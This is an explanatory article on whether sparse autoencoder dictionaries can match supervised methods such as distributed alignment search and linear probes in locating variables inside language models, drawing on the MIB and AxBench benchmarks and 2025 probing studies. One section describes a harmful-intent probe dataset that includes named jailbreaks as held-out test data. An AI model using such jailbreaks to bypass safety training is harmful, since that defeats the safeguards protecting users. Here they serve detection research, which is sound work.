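# Can an unsupervised dictionary objective match supervised subspace search in principle?

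## What are sparse dictionaries and supervised subspace search?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks, today mostly large language models. One standard task is to find where a model stores a particular quantity, called the target variable. For example, a model answering a multiple-choice question may compute the position of the correct option, first to fourth, before printing a letter. If the target variable is that position, the analyst's task is to find which of the model's internal numbers hold it.

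Two families of methods are used to find the part of a model's internal state that matches a target variable. Sparse dictionary learning breaks the internal state down into a long list of reusable components without any information about the target variable, and the analyst then searches the list for components that match. Supervised subspace search uses examples of the target variable to look for the matching part directly. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), supervised search performed better than sparse dictionary learning. Some researchers argue that this gap is unavoidable because training without the target variable cannot reliably produce a component that matches it, while others expect sparse dictionaries to perform as well once they are larger and have better training objectives.

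### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation. An activation has 768 numbers in BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, and several thousand in larger models. Most work on localisation looks at the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

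It would be convenient if each of those numbers stood for one thing, but there is little reason to expect it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, point out that no operation in the residual stream singles out the coordinate axes, so a model can just as well store information along a slanted direction that mixes all of them. The linear representation hypothesis makes this into a general picture. On this view an activation x is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions,

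x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

where each direction f stands for one concept and each weight a for how strongly that concept is present in the input. The dot product of x with a direction gives an estimate of its weight, and adding more of the direction to x should push the model's behaviour accordingly. The true directions in such a theory are its atoms. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts and fails for others. Days of the week are a known awkward case: some models appear to lay them out on a circle, which takes two dimensions.

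A second hypothesis is that there are more atoms than dimensions. A space with 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks and found that they represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, since a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it.

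*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. Each feature has a direction of length one, and the directions are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, the activation's dot products with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative values to zero recovers all three strengths exactly. But if all three features are active with equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can tell that case from the one in which nothing is active. Superposition therefore works when few features are active at once, which is why methods that try to undo it look for sparse solutions.

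Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues note that such neurons can also arise when there are fewer features than neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

A dictionary, in this setting, is a learned list of directions, usually much longer than the activation has dimensions. The aim is to rebuild each activation by adding up a few entries from the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns such a list. In slightly simplified notation, the standard version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline consists of two lines:

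z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder, in the upper line, multiplies the activation by a matrix E with one row per dictionary entry, adds an offset, and sets every negative result to zero (the function ReLU does this). The result z is a list of strengths, one per entry. The decoder multiplies these strengths by a matrix D, whose columns are the dictionary's directions, and adds them up into a reconstruction x̂. One learned unit, with its direction and its strength on each input, is a latent. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to minimise

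loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths, weighted by the constant λ. A count of the active latents would be the ideal penalty, but it stays constant under small changes to the parameters, so it provides no gradient for training. The sum of strengths does provide one, but it shrinks every strength towards zero, including those that should be large. Training can also lower the penalty without any gain in sparsity, by halving the strengths and doubling the length of the columns of D. Implementations therefore usually fix the columns at length one.

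Gao and colleagues prefer a TopK autoencoder. Its encoder keeps the k largest strengths on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no penalty and is just the reconstruction error. They trained a dictionary of 16 million latents this way on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Other variants, such as gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, change how a latent activates.

In all of these, the loss contains the activation, its reconstruction and, in some versions, the strengths of the latents. The objective is unsupervised because the loss uses no labels, pairs of contrasting inputs or description of a task. For example, the loss function for an SAE trained on general text is the same whether or not the person training it has multiple-choice questions in mind.

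### Causal models and interchange interventions

Supervised subspace search begins with a guess about how a neural network solves a task. The guess is a causal model, which is a small set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Researchers test the guess by making the same change to the causal model and the network and comparing the results.

An interchange intervention tests whether part of a network's activation corresponds to a variable in a causal model. It runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces that part of the activation with the value it takes on another input, the counterfactual. It then makes the same replacement for the variable in the causal model. If the part and the variable do correspond, the two outputs agree.

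*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the procedure with a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs. The causal model stores each input in its own variable, then combines them. The network has two hidden neurons, and its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. Its output is the sum of the two neurons minus 1.8, and a positive output counts as true. For the inputs (1, 1), the neurons' values are 0.60 and 1.28, so the output is 0.08, which is true. For (0, 1), the values are −0.34 and 0.94, so the output is −1.2, which is false.

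With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the counterfactual, swapping the first variable in the causal model turns false-and-true into true-and-true, so the answer should flip to true. If we assume that the network's first neuron holds this variable and swap that neuron, the neurons hold 0.60 and 0.94, the output is −0.26, and the answer stays false. This makes the guess about the algorithm look wrong, but the swap failed because the variable lies along a direction that no single neuron lines up with. If we rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees before the swap, its coordinates become (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the counterfactual. After we swap the first coordinate and undo the rotation, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28, the output is 0.08, and the answer flips to true, as it should.

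Real networks rarely agree with a causal model on every pair of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction.

### Distributed alignment search

In the toy network the right rotation is known in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, finds it by gradient descent:

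1. Choose a layer, a token position, and a number k of dimensions to give to the target variable.
2. Start with a random orthogonal matrix, that is, a change of coordinates that preserves lengths and angles.
3. Take a base input and a counterfactual input, rotate both activations, overwrite the first k coordinates of the base with those of the counterfactual, and rotate back.
4. Let the network finish from the edited activation, and measure how far its output lies from the one the causal model predicts after the same swap.
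5. Adjust the rotation to reduce that difference, and repeat over many pairs of inputs.

The network's own weights stay frozen throughout, so training changes only the choice of directions. Call the base activation x, the counterfactual one x′, and let U be the matrix whose k columns are the chosen directions. The edited activation is then

x + UUᵀ(x′ − x)

The intervention takes the difference between the two activations, keeps the part that lies in the subspace, and adds that part to the base. Everything outside the subspace keeps its base value. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this remainder as a separate subspace for activity that is irrelevant to the variables in the causal model.

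In the original method, the analyst chooses k. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) replaced the manual search for k with a mask trained along with the rotation.

An early experiment shows the advantage of searching over subspaces instead of groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, both equal or both unequal. The natural causal model checks each pair separately and compares the results. In the first layer of a network with 16 hidden neurons, DAS found subspaces for the two checks with an IIA of 100% on the training pairs. The best assignment of the same variables to groups of neurons, found by brute-force search, reached 60%. Later work has questioned how strongly a high IIA supports the subspace that produced it, but DAS has become the standard search procedure.

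### Linear probes

Probing is an older supervised method that does not use interventions. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probing classifier as a classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's internal representations. In a linear probe, the prediction depends on a single weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, w·x + b. The analyst needs only labelled inputs, not a causal model, counterfactuals, or a second pass through the network.

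A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present in the activation and easy to read out, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues stress that even networks with random weights make many properties of their inputs linearly readable, so a probe can succeed on information that the trained model doesn't use. DAS addresses this by training on how the output changes when the contents of the subspace change.

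A poor probe result also doesn't prove that a feature is absent. Shi and colleagues consider two independent on/off features stored as a single number, their difference. The best linear probe for either feature explains half of its variance, however rare the features are. A decoder with a ReLU comes close to explaining all of it as the features become rare.

An ordinary probe may use every coordinate at once, so it reveals little about where the information is. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, therefore used k-sparse probing, which limits the probe to at most k coordinates, and kept k small. They found, among other things, single neurons that detect French text. Shi and colleagues report that removing one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron can evidently be a good detector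 even when the model depends on it very little.

### One question, both methods

The multiple-choice task in MIB is a convenient worked example. One prompt contains the statement that salmon meat is pink, a question about its colour, and four lettered options. In the counterfactual version, the right answer is in a different position and the options have different letters.

| | Options in order | Correct position | Correct letter |
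|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A gray, B black, C white, D pink | 4 | D |
| Counterfactual | E gray, Z black, F pink, L white | 3 | F |

Mueller and colleagues propose a causal model that first computes the position of the correct option, then looks up the letter at that position in the prompt. The target variable is the position.

The two prompts are designed so that the model's answer shows which variable the intervention carried over. Without any intervention, the model should answer D. If the intervention carries over only the position, the causal model takes "third" from the counterfactual, looks up the third letter in the base prompt, and answers C. If it carries over the letter instead, the answer is F. Swapping the whole activation tends to mix the two variables, because an activation can contain both. The letters have to vary between prompts because if every prompt used A to D, the third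 letter would always be C, and neither a probe nor an intervention could distinguish the position from the letter.

Mueller and colleagues tried DAS layer by layer at the last token of the prompt and at the token of the correct letter. On each pair, DAS swaps k = 16 rotated coordinates, and the loss falls as the model's output moves towards C. Training took eight passes over about 300 examples and produced a set of 16 directions for this one variable. In Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, the resulting subspaces isolated the position in the middle layers, first at the correct letter's token and then at the last token.

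The dictionary approach starts with a pretrained SAE. Mueller and colleagues took theirs from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The encoder converts the base activation into a list of latent strengths, z, and the counterfactual activation into another, z′. The dictionary's latents are unlabeled, so it is not yet clear which of them, if any, represent the position.

To find them, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask m with one number between 0 and 1 for each latent. A latent with a mask value of 1 takes its strength from the counterfactual, and one with 0 keeps its base strength. The decoder turns the mixture back into an activation. Because an SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, they also add back the base input's reconstruction error, so that an empty mask leaves the model undisturbed. Written out, the edited activation is

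x + D(m ∘ (z′ − z))

where ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The training pairs are the same as for DAS, and so is the target output, C. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, used the same kind of mask to separate a city's country from its continent. A temperature setting falls during training and pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, so that a definite set of latents remains at the end.

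Like the expression for DAS, this one adds a correction to the base activation, and both methods train the correction to bring the model's output closer to the causal model's prediction. DAS learns the directions in U, whereas the dictionary method learns only the mask and keeps the trained SAE's directions in D and the encoder that produces z fixed.

### Building features and selecting them

Every method in the comparison must build features, meaning directions or units that could represent something, and select the ones that represent the target variable. The methods differ in which of these two steps uses information about that variable.

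| Method | How it builds features | How it selects them |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | Trains a rotation on counterfactual pairs | Takes the first k coordinates; no separate step |
| Linear probe | Trains one direction on labels | No separate step |
| SAE with a mask | Trains a dictionary on unlabelled activations | Trains a mask on counterfactual pairs |
| SAE with a k-sparse probe | Trains a dictionary on unlabelled activations | Uses labels to pick k latents |
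| Neurons with a mask | Takes the coordinates as they are | Trains a mask on counterfactual pairs |

Gao and colleagues used k-sparse probing on latents with k equal to one. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, they fitted a separate probe to every latent and recorded the lowest loss. Researchers can also select latents by reading the texts on which each one is most active, or a language model's summary of those texts, and keeping the latents that match the concept they want. Even this requires knowing which concept to look for. Chaudhary and Geiger write that SAE features need further analysis to determine what concept they represent.

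"Unsupervised" describes only how the dictionary is built. When Mueller and colleagues compared SAEs with DAS, they gave both methods the same causal model and the same counterfactual pairs. DAS could use the pairs to learn its directions, while the SAE's directions were already fixed and the pairs could only help select among them. The advantage of an SAE is that one dictionary can serve any number of target variables, including ones nobody had in mind when training it, whereas DAS has to be trained again for each. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend SAEs for exploring what features a model has, and DAS or probes when the target is already known.

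Chaudhary and Geiger observe that an SAE could in principle also match DAS on a known target if its latents spanned the subspace that DAS finds. If it falls short in practice, the selection may have missed a good set of latents, or the dictionary may contain none. More labels, or a better way of using them, can fix a bad selection but not a dictionary in which position and letter share the same latents, because a mask can switch latents on and off but cannot change their directions.

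## What would count as matching, and how large is the measured gap?

A sparse dictionary could match DAS in several ways. In the best case, a single latent could replace the whole supervised subspace. A few selected latents might replace it together, or it might take the directions of hundreds of latents to span the subspace.

The number of latents matters because an analyst can inspect a single latent but can do little with hundreds. Requiring one latent is reasonable for a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a text is in French. It is a demanding standard for the position of the correct option, which has four values and for which Mueller and colleagues gave DAS 16 dimensions. A match that needs most of the dictionary is worth very little, because swapping nearly every latent changes nearly everything in the activation. Mueller and colleagues did not penalize the number of latents their mask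 selects, so MIB is lenient on this point.

A dictionary can also match DAS on average but fail on particular targets. If it did as well as DAS on 90 targets out of 100, its average would be good, but it wouldn't help someone who needs one of the other ten. A method can match DAS on the input pairs used for training but do worse on new ones, or the reverse.

### A matching dictionary always exists

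If the question were only whether some dictionary matches DAS, the answer would be yes. Take the k directions that DAS has found for a target, and call one of them u. Add u to the dictionary as one latent and −u as another, and let each latent's encoder row equal its direction. With the offsets set to zero, the two latents have strengths ReLU(u·x) and ReLU(−u·x). At most one of these is above zero, and the decoder combines them into

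[ReLU(u·x) − ReLU(−u·x)] u = (u·x) u

which is exactly the part of the activation that lies along u. If the mask m selects all 2k latents built this way and no others, the edit is the same as the one DAS makes:

x + D(m ∘ (z′ − z)) = x + UUᵀ(x′ − x)

With k = 16, this takes 32 latents for the position variable. A dictionary with 16,384 latents could hold 512 targets of that size.

However, this construction took its directions from labels. The dispute is about whether training on reconstruction error and sparsity alone would find them, and the construction gives no reason to think it would. One latent of each pair is active on practically every input, so 16 of the 32 latents for position would be active at once, which a sparsity penalty discourages.

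### Why DAS has a built-in lead

For a fixed layer and token position, let S(V) be the IIA on the training pairs when the analyst swaps the contents of a subspace V. DAS searches for the k-dimensional subspace with the highest S. If another method, with or without labels, proposes k independent directions, the analyst can swap the contents of their span. That span is also a k-dimensional subspace, so DAS's search already includes it. The other method's S can therefore equal the maximum that DAS searches for, but can't exceed it.

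With fewer than k directions, the argument also requires the analyst to pad the subspace to k dimensions. This is harmless only if there are spare directions whose contents don't affect the output. Otherwise a larger swap can be worse, because it also replaces information that should have been left unchanged. If DAS searches the smaller sizes as well, the ceiling holds again.

DAS is therefore close to an upper bound by design. Mueller and colleagues call it a skyline for the unsupervised methods and describe its first place as unsurprising. The size of its lead is more informative than the fact that it leads. But the upper bound is less firm than this argument suggests.

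DAS may miss the best subspace because gradient descent can get stuck in a local optimum, and because the smooth loss DAS minimises is only a proxy for IIA.

The ceiling also applies only to the training pairs. An activation in Gemma-2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so DAS with 16 directions adjusts almost 37,000 parameters to fit about 300 examples of the multiple-choice task. A mask over the raw dimensions adjusts only 2,304. A dictionary learns its directions from plentiful unlabelled text, so only the mask that selects among them can overfit the labelled pairs. This could be an advantage when labels are scarce, and probing experiments in 2025 tested for it.

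Finally, an SAE can make edits that DAS can't, because a latent's encoder row and decoder column can point in different directions and its ReLU discards weak readings. In the earlier example, three features in two dimensions have directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ at 120 degrees to each other. If only the second feature is active in the base (x = f₂) and only the first in the counterfactual (x′ = f₁), transferring the first feature and keeping the second should give f₁ + f₂. An SAE that uses these three directions has latent activations (0, 1, 0) for the base and (1, 0, 0) for the counterfactual, so swapping its first latent gives exactly f₁ + f₂. One-dimensional DAS along f₁ gives 1.5f₁ + f₂, because the swap also removes f₂'s component of −½ along f₁. No other single direction gives the right result, and a two-dimensional swap would replace the whole activation and lose the second feature.

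If a model stores its features in superposition, an SAE that found the true atoms could beat DAS, even on the training pairs. In most measurements so far, however, DAS has beaten SAEs.

### The gap on MIB

Chaudhary and Geiger ran an early comparison in 2024 on GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. They tried to change the country that the model assigns to a city without changing the continent, or the reverse, and averaged the accuracy on the two tasks. In the early layers, DAS scored about 95, while a mask over raw neurons and the best of four public SAEs each scored about 70. The other three SAEs scored between 39 and 64 in the two layers with detailed results.

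With the best SAE and a mask targeting the country at layer 1, the model gave the new country in 95% of cases but kept the right continent in only 51%. The selected latents transferred the continent along with the country. Chaudhary and Geiger also found that, with three of the four SAEs at that layer, replacing an activation with its reconstruction, without any swap, made the model lose a third or more of its knowledge of the cities. MIB adds the reconstruction error back to guard against this kind of damage.

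Mueller and colleagues extended the comparison to newer models and more tasks. Besides the multiple-choice questions about colours (MCQA), they used:

- ARC Easy, a set of school science questions with four options each, with the same causal model as MCQA;
- RAVEL, a set of prompts about the country, continent and language of a city;
- two-digit addition, where the target variable is whether the ones digits produce a carry.

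The experiments used SAEs on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and kept only inputs that the model answered correctly both with and without the counterfactual change. They compared DAS, masks over raw dimensions, masks over SAE latents, and a baseline that swaps the whole activation. Each layer's score comes from its highest-scoring token position. The table gives the IIA in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

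| Target | Model | DAS | Masked raw dimensions | Masked SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, MCQA | Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position, MCQA | Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer position, ARC Easy | Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Answer letter, MCQA | Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
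| Continent, RAVEL | Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country, RAVEL | Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Carry, addition | Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry, addition | Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Across the 16 combinations of model and target with scores for both DAS and SAEs, DAS scores 14 points higher than the SAE latents on the layer average and 11 points higher at the best layer. On the layer average, masked raw dimensions fall about halfway between the two and beat the SAE latents in all 16 cases. At the best layer, the SAE latents score one point higher than masked raw dimensions in three cases.

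The comparison with raw dimensions counts more against SAEs than the comparison with DAS. The ceiling argument implies that DAS should win, but it doesn't explain why a trained dictionary should do worse than the model's raw dimensions when both get the same supervision at the selection stage. At least in these tests, training the dictionary produced features that were less useful for the targets than the raw dimensions were.

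The gap depends a lot on the target. For the answer position it averages about 22 points on either measure. For the answer letter it is 17 points on the layer average but less than 5 at the best layer, partly because the letter is easy to change near the end of the network. At the last layer and last token the model is about to output the letter, so swapping the whole activation is bound to work. The gaps on RAVEL look smaller, at 9 and 11 points, but half of the prompts there ask about an attribute that should stay the same, so a method that changed nothing would score around 50. Relative to that baseline, the SAE latents' average of 64 for the continent is a gain of 14 points, a bit more than half of the 25 points DAS gains with its score of 75. Their average of 49 for the country is no better than changing nothing.

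In all four comparisons, the SAE latents score lower on position at their best layer than a swap of the whole activation, for example 65 against 77 on MCQA with Gemma-2. If a mask selects every latent, the edited activation is the counterfactual's reconstruction plus the base's reconstruction error. If the SAE reconstructed activations perfectly, this would be the whole counterfactual activation, so the mask could at least have equalled that baseline by selecting everything. Either the reconstruction error contains information about position that the model relies on, or training settled on a worse mask than the one that selects everything. Both would lower the score even if no latent mixed position with letter. Mueller and colleagues don't separate these causes, so badly aligned latents may not explain the whole gap.

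### Where DAS does not win

Masked raw dimensions beat DAS at the best layer in 4 of the 16 cases. Three of these involve the answer letter, where the margins are one to five points. This doesn't contradict the ceiling argument, because Mueller and colleagues limited DAS to half of the activation's dimensions for the letter, while the mask could select any number of them, even all.

The fourth case is the carry in Gemma-2, where every method is near chance, so the SAE latents match DAS only in that both fail. Gemma-2 splits numbers into single digits, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no carry variable or may store it in a non-linear form. Scores are higher in Llama-3.1, but much of that success may be spurious because it came from counterfactuals in which the carry always changed together with the tens digit of the answer. DAS failed completely with randomly chosen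 counterfactuals, so a high DAS score does not prove that the model has the variable.

Mueller and colleagues say they did not search exhaustively for good hyperparameters for any method, including the masks and DAS, and they expect room for improvement on every task. A better-tuned mask might recover some of the 14 points, though better tuning would presumably help the raw dimensions too.

### Newer results on the benchmark

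*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results of the BlackboxNLP workshop's open competition on MIB. Only one team entered the track on locating variables. Both of its methods extended DAS and so used the same supervision. One adds a non-linear function (tanh) to the rotated features, and the other adds a small neural network. On RAVEL with Llama-3.1, the simpler version raised the layer average from 75 to 84 for the continent, from 58 to 70 for the country and from 63 to 72 for the language. The gains on MCQA were at most four points, which is small given that each test set has only 50 questions.

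The competition therefore widened the gap. For the country in Llama-3.1, the SAE latents' average of 50 is now 20 points behind the best supervised score instead of 8. The competition may also show that the DAS baseline scored well below what DAS can achieve. According to the organisers, the small network is active only during training. If the final edit is linear and no larger than the baseline's, ordinary DAS could have found the same subspace but didn't. However, the organisers warn that very flexible supervised methods can find variables that the model doesn't have. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) illustrates this with non-linear maps that score well even at layers where linear ones fail.

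Muratore and Mathis (2026) report in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that a method can reach DAS's level with less information about the target than DAS requires. Like DAS, their method trains a subspace by swapping its contents between prompts, but the analyst doesn't write a causal model, label the right answers or prepare matched pairs. For the position variable, the analyst only lists each prompt's option letters in order and specifies that a swap should transfer the model's preference among them. If the model favours the fourth option in one prompt, then after the swap it should favour the fourth option in the other, whatever letter that is. The training targets come from the model's own probabilities, whether or not its answers are correct, and the prompts are paired at random.

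Muratore and Mathis found that this method performed about as well as DAS on MIB with the same amount of data and training. So the search doesn't need correct answers or curated counterfactuals. It still needs a description of the target, which makes it supervised in the sense that matters here. Someone has to specify that the fourth option in one prompt corresponds to the fourth in another, and an SAE's loss doesn't include that information.

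*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) also made progress without labels. It replaced the SAE with a mixture of factor analyzers, an older statistical model that divides the space of activations into regions and gives each region a centre and a few directions of its own. The paper reports that this model outperformed large SAEs on MIB, beat masked raw dimensions on 5 of 8 tasks and was often competitive with DAS. That is weaker than matching DAS on every target, but it suggests that some of the gap on MIB comes from SAEs in particular rather than from unsupervised training as such.

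### Does the gap come from the dictionary or from the selection?

A second benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), includes SAEs with and without supervised selection. It tests how well methods detect a concept in a text and how well they steer a model, which means pushing its output towards the concept. For each layer tested, *AxBench* took 500 concepts from automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with a latent. On detection, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these latents scored 0.695 and the best supervised method scored 0.942. Using labels to choose a different single latent for each concept from the same dictionary raised the score to 0.917, which closed about nine-tenths of the detection gap.

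Using labels to choose the latents did not improve steering. On a scale from 0 to 2, the latents scored 0.165 with their original descriptions and 0.157 when labels chose them. The best supervised direction scored 0.543, and prompting the model scored 0.894. Linear probes, which are supervised, scored only 0.098, so labels alone don't guarantee good steering. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to shallow automatic descriptions.

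Later work found that choosing latents by their effect on the output helps more. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, amplified each latent on a neutral prompt and checked whether the words associated with it became more likely. After they discarded latents with little effect, steering scores at two layers of Gemma-2 9B were 0.546 and 0.470, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. The filter explains only part of the improvement, since their unfiltered latents already scored 0.293 and 0.387.

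Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) went further in *Steering LLMs?* by matching latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, steering performed as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but worse than prompting. They could not steer Llama-3.1 well.

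These results show that much of the reported steering gap came from picking and describing the wrong latents. They are weaker evidence about a target chosen in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen started from the dictionary and kept the concepts it represents well, and filtering by output effect likewise drops concepts whose latents don't work. An analyst looking for the position of the correct answer can't swap it for a variable the SAE happens to have learned.

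Ranking latents one by one is evidently a poor way to assemble a set. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested sets of 100 to 1,500 top-ranked latents and found that steering improved quickly at first, then levelled off or got worse, because the additional latents had little effect or a harmful one. The mask in MIB avoids this problem because it is trained on all latents together and on the target itself. Missing labels at the selection stage therefore can't explain the gap on MIB. The remaining possible explanations are the mask's training, the reconstruction error and the dictionary's directions.

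## What did the 2025 probing results show, and why did Google DeepMind deprioritise SAE research?

Supervised methods have a built-in advantage on inputs that resemble their training data. New kinds of input are a fairer test, because a method that uses labels to find directions may also fit accidental patterns in the labelled examples. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published such a test. They had expected probes built on SAE latents to outperform ordinary probes, but the SAE probes did worse. The team announced that it was deprioritising fundamental SAE research, meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves.

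### Why sparse probes were supposed to generalise

Nobody knows which features a language model really uses, so a dictionary can't be checked against them. Smith and colleagues instead looked for a practical task that people outside interpretability care about and where SAEs should have an advantage. They reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with hard problems such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something new possible.

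Google DeepMind's researchers trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on data from a different distribution. A probe can learn noise, spurious correlations and the true signal from its training data. Noise is specific to individual examples and becomes harmless with enough data. Spurious correlations hold throughout the training distribution but not outside it, while the true signal holds in both.

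An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning that it uses the whole activation, so it can easily pick up spurious correlations. Smith and colleagues assumed that a concept like harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few atoms, such as danger or violence, and that the SAE represents each atom with one latent or a small cluster of latents. A k-sparse probe would then use only those latents, so it should generalise better to unfamiliar data.

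### The harmful-intent experiment

The probes had to detect whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful. The label depends on the request, not the model's response, so a harmful prompt is labelled harmful even if a jailbreak (wording that bypasses a model's safety training) gets the model to comply.

For training, Smith and colleagues took harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. The out-of-distribution prompts came from other collections, including one of requests that look harmful but aren't. The team added four jailbreaks to the training data and kept two others, Evil Confidant and Pliny, for the out-of-distribution test. They also made harmless prompts that contain harmful text, for instance by asking only how many words the text has, and held some of these variations back for the same test. The final dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples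 and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

The probes read layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a version trained for chat. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Dense probes scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. Single SAE latents did clearly worse and could not fit the training set. Combining five or more latents nearly closed the gap in distribution, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data. But these sparse probes lost more accuracy out of distribution than the dense ones, whereas the hypothesis predicted they would lose less.

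The public Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on ordinary pretraining text, without the model's own chat responses, so they might have lacked features specific to chat, which could explain their weaker performance. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones. Both approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the dense probes. In some cases the best single latent came close to matching the dense probes.

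Smith and colleagues also tried adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data, in varying amounts, and saw no significant effect. These SAEs trained on the same prompts that the probes had to classify, but their loss still didn't use labels for which prompts were harmful. Smith and colleagues suspect their setup was too noisy to detect modest differences between training methods, so this result is only weak evidence that the labels matter more than the choice of text.

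### What the reconstruction loses

A sparse probe can fail because the information is spread over too many latents, or because the SAE has discarded it. To check for the second problem, Smith and colleagues trained dense probes, which can use every direction, on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. The table shows how much AUROC these probes lost compared with dense probes on the original activations.

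| SAE | Training data | Test data, same distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss of 0.048 is large relative to the original probe's error rate. That probe misranked at most about one pair of prompts in a thousand, while the probe on Gemma Scope reconstructions misranked about one in twenty.

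Nearly all of the loss in probe performance appears out of distribution. The reconstructions still contain enough information to separate harmful from harmless prompts in the training data, but the pattern the probe learns there doesn't generalise as well. Either the SAE discarded part of the true signal, or it weakened that signal enough to make a spurious one easier to learn.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs in one respect. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, and Smith and colleagues noticed this because one of the best SAE latents responded to question marks. They removed such cues before the final tests, which presumably helped the dense probes too. They think they could have found the problem by other means, given more time.

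### A wider test on 113 datasets

Harmful intent is only one concept, and it might be an unlucky choice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The main results are for Gemma 2 9B, with a replication on Llama-3.1 8B. The study isn't fully independent of the DeepMind one, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

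For each task, the SAE probe used the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. Kantamneni and colleagues then imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and applies it to the test data. The practitioner started with five standard methods, ranging from logistic regression (the usual linear probe) to small neural networks, and the researchers measured how much the test score improved when SAE probes were added. They selected methods on validation data because, with many SAEs to choose from, one will often beat the baseline by luck, and a researcher who picks it by its test score will report an advantage that no practitioner could have obtained.

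With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had largely expected this, because a helpful inductive bias matters least when data are plentiful. So they focused on four harder conditions.

| Condition | What they varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
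| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No average gain |
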